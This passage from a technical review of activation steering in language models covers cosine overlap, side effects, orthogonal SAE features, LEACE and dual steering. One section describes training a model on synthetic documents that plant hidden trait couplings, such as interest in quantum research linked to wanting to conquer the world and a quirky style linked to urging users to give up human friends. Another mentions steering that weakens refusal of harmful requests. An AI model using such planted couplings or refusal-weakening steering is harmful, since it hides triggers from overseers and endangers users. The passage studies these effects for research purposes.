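The strongest evidence that the cosine predicts side effects comes from word meanings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of antonyms. They added one direction to the residual stream wherever a word appeared in the prompt, then asked the model to rate that word on a different scale. For example, steering "piano" towards beautiful might make the model more likely to call it soft.

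Across the pairs of scales, the cosine strongly predicted both the sign and the size of the spillover. The result held in Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Both the spillover and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the Llama models 30 or 50 percent of the way through the network, and only at the tokens of the word in question. The change therefore had to pass through many later blocks, including attention, before affecting the answer.

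*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had already found the same relationship at the start of the network, by editing the vectors that Gemma-3 models look up for each token. In the smallest model, for the scales with the most similar directions, editing along one scale changed ratings on the other by about 10 percentage points on average. The cosines between directions also had a correlation of 0.76 with the results of a human survey. When people who rated a word as kind also tended to rate it as soft, the directions for those two scales tended to be close.

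These directions overlap far more than chance would produce. If the 32 directions in the later study were orthogonal, any three principal components would account for about 9 percent of their variance. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the first three accounted for more than 45 percent. The direct overlap r·v, which is the first term in the formula for small changes, may be large enough here to outweigh the contributions of the later blocks. The test also involves choosing between antonyms like those that define the directions, so the readout vectors are probably similar to the steering vectors.

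Neither condition has to hold for a behaviour such as thoroughness, which a judge scores over a whole reply. Over a whole reply, steering can also act through the text the model has already written. For example, once a steered model has written a long list of points, that list becomes part of its input for the rest of the reply and can change other behaviours.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) found that the angles between steering directions were closely related to their side effects in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed directions for four emotions from recordings of ten speakers, steered the model while it spoke 720 neutral sentences, and used a classifier to score the emotion in its voice.

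| Steered towards | Scored angry | Scored happy | Scored sad | Scored surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Happy | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 |
| Sad | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 |
| Surprised | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 |

Only sadness came through clearly. To judge whether the angles could explain this, Kuli computed each emotion's direction twice, from separate halves of the speakers. The two angry directions had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between angry and surprised. The two happy directions had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happy and surprised. These three emotions were almost as similar to one another as each was to a second estimate of itself. For sadness, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. Without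 the second estimates, a cosine of 0.60 between two emotions would be hard to interpret, because it would be unclear how similar two estimates of the same emotion are.

The overlap caused at least part of the confusion. When Kuli removed half of the component that the directions share, steering towards anger raised the angry score to 0.288 and lowered the happy score to 0.162. Removing all of it left an angry score of only 0.016, so the shared component also helped make the voice sound angry.

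Even here, the angles don't explain everything. The closest emotion to anger was surprise, but steering towards anger mostly raised the happy score. Steering towards happiness hardly changed the angry score. The model's own tendencies probably matter. Its unsteered voice already sounded somewhat happy, and when Kuli had it reproduce real recordings, it kept 85 percent of the happy score but only 40 percent of the angry one.

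A large cosine, compared with a suitable baseline, is therefore good evidence that steering one concept will affect the other, but a small cosine is much weaker evidence that it won't. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found significant side effects at every level of cosine similarity.

Directions with a small cosine between them do sometimes have largely separate effects. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions that change how a model describes its attitude to risk with directions that change its actual choices. The two groups were geometrically separate, and removing the self-report directions preserved 92 to 97 percent of the steering effects on choices. The researchers needed the removal test to show that the effects were separate, because the angles alone would not have been enough evidence.

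### Side effects learned from documents

*Behavioral Couplings* describes how training can link two unrelated traits, creating a new side effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two traits, such as Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees. They mixed in a similar amount of ordinary web text. After training, the model still showed neither trait in its answers.

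They then computed a steering vector for the first trait, added it at a single layer, and asked the model ten questions about the second trait. For Acaciawl, they steered the model towards owls and asked about its favourite tree. They repeated this at each of the 32 layers and at several strengths. In a further test, they made the first trait's vector orthogonal to the second's by subtracting its projection onto the second.

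The table gives the highest rate at which the second trait appeared at any layer and strength.

| Trait steered | Trait measured | Original vector | Overlap removed | Model without the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Naming the acacia as its favourite tree | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Interest in quantum research | Wanting to conquer the world | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Urging users to give up human friends | 70% | 60% | 0% |

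Steering with the overlap removed still produced the first trait in every answer at the best setting. In the model that had not been trained on the documents, the second trait did not appear at any layer or strength, so the training must have created the connection.

The exact percentages are less informative because each setting had only ten answers, so the difference between 60 and 70 percent is a single answer. The second trait appeared only at some layers and strengths, and the most effective ones changed after the projection. The table gives only the highest rate in each case, so removing the overlap could have made the second trait rarer on average without lowering these maximums much.

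Other experiments in the study also support a learned connection. When a system prompt told the document-trained model to love owls, it named the acacia in 56 percent of answers, compared with none for the original model. Fine-tuning on the first trait brought out the second in 49 to 93 percent of answers across the three characters. Fine-tuning on a similar trait that the documents did not describe, such as loving eagles instead of owls, brought it out in at most 10 percent.

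These connections can also form chains. The researchers added documents that linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. They then fine-tuned the model only to explain science like a rubber duck. The model recommended whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document mentioned both whisky and the rubber duck style.

Some connections between traits may be one-way. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style made the model discourage friendships, but fine-tuning it to discourage friendships never produced the rubber-duck style. The researchers suggest that the plain style of the second set of training answers may have suppressed it.

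### Telling the causes apart

A side effect can come from direct overlap between two directions, from what later layers do with the change, or from an association learned in training. These need different tests:

| Cause | Where the side effect starts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct overlap | At the steered layer | Remove the overlap and steer again |
| Later computation | After the steered layer | Hold later components at their usual values |
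| Learned association | Either place | Compare with a copy of the model that lacks the training |

The causes can coincide, because a model can store a learned association as overlap between directions. The association between beauty and softness seems to be stored at least partly this way, which is why the cosine predicts it. The association between owls and acacias remained after the measured overlap was removed, so later computation is a natural explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out overlap that the measurement missed.

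One reason is that a difference of means gives a single direction, and a trait may depend on several. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied steering vectors that made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Removing the standard refusal direction from these vectors restored only part of the lost safety. Removing a direction they had trained for this purpose restored most or all of it while largely preserving the intended effect. The steering vectors therefore contained a damaging component that was mostly left out of the usual estimate of the refusal direction.

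Removing directions one at a time can also give a false impression of independence. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reports that steering vectors based on risk dispositions kept an average of 72 percent of their effect on self-reports after the removal of any one of the other groups of self-report directions, but the effect largely disappeared when all the other groups were removed together.

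Another problem with *Behavioral Couplings* is that it makes the owl steering vector orthogonal to the acacia steering vector, but not necessarily to the direction along which the model reads the acacia preference. Steering with the projected owl vector may therefore still change the acacia reading at the steered layer.

Swapping steering vectors between the models could help locate the association. In the control without documents, the researchers computed a new owl vector from the original model, so both the vector and the later layers differed from the main experiment. If they added the document-trained model's owl vector to the original model and acacias began to appear in its answers, the association would have to be in the vector itself. If acacias appeared only in the document-trained model's answers, even when it was steered with the original model's owl vector, the association would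 have to be in how that model processes the added vector.

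## Does forcing directions to be orthogonal make interventions cleaner?

Orthogonality is weak evidence that two features are independent, but building it into a model could still be useful. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, retrained a language model around nearly orthogonal features. When they swapped one person's name for another inside the model, the new name appeared in 75 percent of answers, compared with 62 percent without the orthogonality penalty. There is weaker evidence that the penalty reduced side effects, and attempts to make steering vectors orthogonal in ordinary models have had mixed results.

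### Why build orthogonal features?

The direct overlap r·v is the only part of a side effect that researchers can set to zero without knowing what later layers do. Removing this overlap often achieves little in a trained model, because the model may read a feature along a different direction from the one they measured. A designer can avoid this problem by fixing the feature directions before training the rest of the network, so that later layers learn to use them.

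Low overlap also makes it clearer which features are present. In the pentagon, A and C together produced the same vector as a weak B, so nobody could have said which features to edit. Miller and colleagues restate a classical result that rules this out. If the largest cosine between any two features has size μ_max, every combination of up to K features gives a different vector as long as

K < ½(1 + 1/μ_max)

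Their main experiment has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, so the guarantee would require every cosine to be below 0.026. The Welch bound barely allows this, since it requires the largest cosine to be at least 0.020. Among that many random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness for at most four active features. Lower overlap makes confusion less likely even where the guarantee doesn't apply.

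### A bound on unintended change

Miller and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an intervention can go wrong. Suppose the model's state is a sum of n features with unit-length directions f₁, …, fₙ, and the model reads each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature k by δ(fₖ·fⱼ). An ideal intervention would change only the reading of feature j.

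Let μ be the average squared cosine over all pairs of features. Averaged over the features one could intervene on, the squared distance between the model's output probabilities and the ideal ones is at most

½‖A‖² (B + δ²(n − 1)μ)

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the output responds to the readings, and B is the squared error in the readings before any intervention. If the active features are chosen at random and have independent values, B is also proportional to μ, so lowering the average overlap lowers the whole bound.

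The bound can't become small when there are many more features than dimensions. The minimum total overlap given earlier implies that (n − 1)μ is at least n/d − 1, which is 27.4 for the main experiment. Random directions give about 28.4. The squared distance between two sets of output probabilities is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative unless ‖A‖δ is below about 0.38. The penalty can therefore help mainly by removing overlap beyond what random directions would have. Miller and colleagues report that SAE features do overlap a great deal.

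In a small simulation to test the theory, with 12 features in 8 dimensions, the mismatch was smaller when the features overlapped less, although the bound was well above the measured values.

The theory also leaves out later layers. Only a single matrix and a softmax sit between the readings and the output, so the bound covers the direct overlap r·v but not the terms that later blocks add. Finding out whether orthogonal features help in the middle of a transformer requires experiments.

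### Swapping names in maths problems

To test this, Miller and colleagues took an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B and retrained it with an added penalty of

λ Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ)²

summed over pairs of features. To save computation, they applied it to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then froze the feature directions, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the language model around it on maths problems. The later layers receive only what passes through the SAE, which keeps the 20 strongest features at each token. They made four versions, with λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The overlap fell as λ rose, while accuracy on a standard test of school maths did not change significantly.

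The main intervention used 30 word problems and 12 features for male first names. Whenever the feature for one name became active, the researchers switched it off and switched on the feature for another, giving 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The old name almost always disappeared. The new name appeared more often with each increase in λ, from 62.2 percent with no penalty to 74.9 percent with the strictest.

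This is a gain in the intended effect, but it is little evidence about side effects. Accuracy after the swap was about the same in all four versions, so the penalty made no difference to it. Accuracy is also an easy test to pass here, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the person's name.

Two other metrics come closer to measuring side effects. One is the share of the original answer's words that remain in the edited answer, in the same order. The other is how much the mix of active SAE features changes, with a smaller change being better. The researchers also ran the experiment with animals and locations in place of names.

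| λ | Names: text kept | Names: feature change | Animals: text kept | Animals: feature change | Locations: text kept | Locations: feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

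The strictest penalty did better than no penalty in five of the six columns, though often by little. The two weaker penalties did worse than none for both names and locations, even though they reduced the overlap. If overlap were the main cause of these changes, results should improve steadily down each column. The clearest gain was for animals, where accuracy after the swap also rose, from 62.8 to 72.5 percent.

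The penalty may have improved the name swaps by discouraging near-duplicate features. If an SAE spreads "Mike" over several similar features, switching on one of them adds only part of the concept. With the strictest penalty, the model used only about two-thirds as many features as it did without a penalty, which fits this explanation. Using fewer features may also account for some of the reduction in overlap.

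The improvement in name swaps is probably not specific to Gemma. Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, using a smaller SAE three-quarters of the way through the network. The new name again appeared more often as λ rose, and the two strictest penalties also removed the old name more reliably. But each version in the main experiment came from a single training run, and the error bars account only for variation in the choice of test examples, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

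Miller and colleagues' results apply to models that have adapted to a particular set of features, so they don't show that orthogonal directions found in an ordinary model would behave as well. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and others introduced in 2025, also trains an SAE to have orthogonal features, but Miller and colleagues enforce orthogonality over the full set of features and fine-tune the language model to use them.

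Even here, how later layers use a feature depends on context. When the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem correctly. The inserted feature doesn't represent a person, so the rest of the network must have combined it with information that a person belonged in the sentence.

### Making steering vectors orthogonal afterwards

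Changing only the steering vectors takes much less compute than changing the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried this on two behaviours that are hard to separate: yielding to pressure, where a model abandons a correct answer just because the user doubts it, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training against yielding often damages rational updating. In one case, it reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points and rational updating by about 50.

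The steering directions for the two behaviours had average cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across four models and four datasets. Ma and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector its projection onto the other:

y′ = y − (y·u)u

u′ = u − (u·y)y

where y and u are the yielding and updating directions, scaled to length 1. Each new vector is orthogonal to the other's original direction, but the new vectors are not orthogonal to each other. If the original cosine is c, the new one is −c. For c = 0.6, they are like the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) from the first section, which have a cosine of −0.6. This is still a sensible choice, because steering along y′ leaves the reading along u unchanged. A researcher who instead made the two final vectors orthogonal to each other would generally lose this property for at least one of them.

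Ma and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, place of intervention and goal on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted a combination as selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as their own claim.

| Model | Selective with original vectors | Selective after removing overlap |
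|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The total rose from 5 to 10, but many of these verdicts depend on very few answers, because the test set has only 120 questions. In the best result for Llama-3.2, the model yielded on two fewer questions out of 45 and updated correctly on one more out of 75 in each test. Gemma's best result came from the original vectors, which reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points in the two tests. With the overlap removed, the same combination reduced yielding by 7.7 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 8.6.

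The benefit may be limited because the behaviours share parts of the network as well as a direction. Of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, between 38 and 90 percent were shared. Two orthogonal changes can both activate a shared neuron, which may also explain why the owl vector still brought out acacias after projection.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of steering towards several traits at once. Adding the trait vectors works poorly when some partly cancel. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the directions for sounding concise and sounding expert had a cosine of −0.45 at layer 14. ORBIT finds an orthonormal basis (mutually orthogonal directions of length 1) for the space that the trait vectors span. It then rotates the part of the model's state in that space towards whichever traits are lacking and leaves the rest of the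 state unchanged.

Despite its name, ORBIT (Orthogonal Rotation-Based Intervention Technique) keeps the trait directions at their original angles. Its basis only describes the space they share. Ghasemi and colleagues also tried a method closer to orthogonalisation, which steers towards one trait and then keeps only the part of the second trait's change that is perpendicular to the plane used for the first. The table gives scores out of 10 from an AI judge.

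| Method | Empathy | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 |
| Both changes added | 6.88 | 1.88 |
| Perpendicular, empathy first | 7.56 | 2.00 |
| Perpendicular, sycophancy first | 7.25 | 2.00 |
| ORBIT | 8.75 | 3.44 |

The perpendicular method hardly affected sycophancy in either order. However, adding the two changes without any projection didn't increase it either, so orthogonality probably didn't cause the failure. ORBIT raised both traits and kept the text nearly as coherent as before. Its scores on six general ability tests mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model's. The main evaluation scored only the target traits, so it doesn't show whether ORBIT has fewer side effects on other behaviours.

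### Angles that change with depth

Ghasemi and colleagues found that the directions for the same pair of traits could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The cosine between the directions for yielding and updating also varied. In Gemma-3-4B, it was close to 1 at some middle layers on TruthfulQA but negative at some layers on two other datasets.

The blocks between two layers can easily make orthogonal directions non-orthogonal. For example, if they leave (1, 0) unchanged and turn (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), the cosine between the two goes from 0 to −0.45. To preserve every right angle, the combined effect of the blocks on small changes would have to be a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, and nothing in training requires this. Making directions orthogonal by projection at one layer therefore doesn't ensure that they will be orthogonal at later layers.

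Orthogonal parts may also belong to the same concept. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a concept's direction into a part shared by several contexts and an orthogonal remainder for each context. For harmful requests, the two contexts are direct questions and requests disguised as role-play or hypotheticals. The training objective encourages the remainder to predict harmfulness too, so both parts are meant to carry information about the same concept. Karlekar and colleagues report that adding the remainder can improve interventions when the context is known.

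### Removing a concept altogether

Some researchers want to erase a concept so thoroughly that no linear probe can detect it. Early methods trained a probe, deleted its direction by orthogonal projection, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. This can remove far more than necessary when features are correlated.

In the earlier example where tense and sentiment have a correlation of 0.8, suppose both also have a mean of 0. After someone deletes the tense axis, a probe can still predict 64 percent of the variation in tense from the sentiment reading. A second round would delete the sentiment axis too, leaving nothing.

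LEACE, a method that Belrose and others published in 2023, uses the covariance of the data to remove all linear information about a concept in one step, with the smallest possible average change. In this example it turns (a, b) into

(0, b − 0.8a)

The second coordinate is now the part of sentiment that tense does not predict. It is uncorrelated with tense and keeps 36 percent of its original variance. This edit is not a Euclidean orthogonal projection, because it subtracts a multiple of (1, 0.8) that depends only on the tense reading.

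LEACE turns the state (3, 2) into (0, −0.4), so the sentiment reading changes from positive to slightly negative. Hiding tense from every linear probe requires this change, because a probe could otherwise predict tense from sentiment. But the change is unwanted if the aim is to alter tense and leave sentiment alone. Orthogonal deletion of the tense axis preserves sentiment, so a probe can still use it to predict tense. When features are correlated, no edit can both hide one from every linear probe and leave the other unchanged.

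### Steering by the effect on the output

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output probabilities instead of the angles. Its method, dual steering, works on the model's final vector λ and is designed to change one concept by a chosen amount while altering the rest of the model's prediction as little as possible.

An example shows why ordinary steering can fail even when the relevant directions are orthogonal. Suppose a model is completing "He is my", with three possible words and these unembedding vectors:

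- "father" is at (0, 0),
- "mother" is at (1, 0),
- "friend" is at (1, 1).

The probe for male⇒female is the difference between "mother" and "father", which is (1, 0). The difference between "friend" and "mother" is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the probe. The table compares two ways of making "mother" six times as likely as "father".

| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 10% | 30% |
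| Add a multiple of the probe to λ | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| Dual steering | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Orthogonality guarantees that ordinary steering keeps the odds of "friend" against "mother" at three to one. But this fixes only the ratio of their probabilities, so raising "mother" also raises "friend", which becomes the most likely word even though it is unrelated to the intended change.

Dual steering instead adds the probe to the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's current probability. Here that average moves from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.3). The second coordinate is the probability of "friend", which therefore stays at 30 percent. This requires changing λ by about (3.58, −1.79), which is not a multiple of the probe.

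In general, for a probe β, each small step Δλ solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current probabilities, and ε is a small number. The causal inner product also uses a covariance matrix of these vectors, but gives every token equal weight. The matrix in dual steering depends on the text and changes as steering proceeds, so no single inner product works for all contexts.

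Park and colleagues prove that, among all vectors with a given probe reading, the one closest to the original prediction lies on the dual steering path, provided such a closest vector exists. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under two further assumptions, the same vector also preserves off-target probabilities as well as possible, meaning the combined probability of each pair, such as "father" and "mother", and the separate probabilities of neutral words such as "friend". The assumptions are that the concept divides every pair in the same ratio and that the probe reading completely determines the concept's probability.

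The researchers tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with changes such as verb⇒third-person and English⇒French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. It generally preserved off-target probabilities and their ranking better than ordinary steering, which adds the probe. In one example, they tried to change the verb that would follow "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" to its third-person form. Ordinary steering moved much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, ordinary steering temporarily ranked a picture containing both first.

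Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well, especially when most of the probability was already on words that belong to a pair and little leaked to neutral words. The assumption about the probe also did not hold exactly. At the same probe reading, the concept was usually less likely along the dual steering path than in natural contexts. Dual steering still did better overall, so its practical benefit doesn't seem to require that the assumptions hold exactly.

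Park and colleagues tested only the final vector, where no later blocks can respond, and they leave the geometry of the middle layers for future work. The formula for small changes indicates what an extension might involve. If J carries a change at an earlier layer to the final one, the matrix on the left becomes

Jᵀ Cov(γ | λ) J

The least disruptive direction then depends on both the probe and how the later blocks respond to the particular text. Intervening along that direction would still protect only the prediction of the next token, whereas behaviours such as sycophancy develop over a whole reply.
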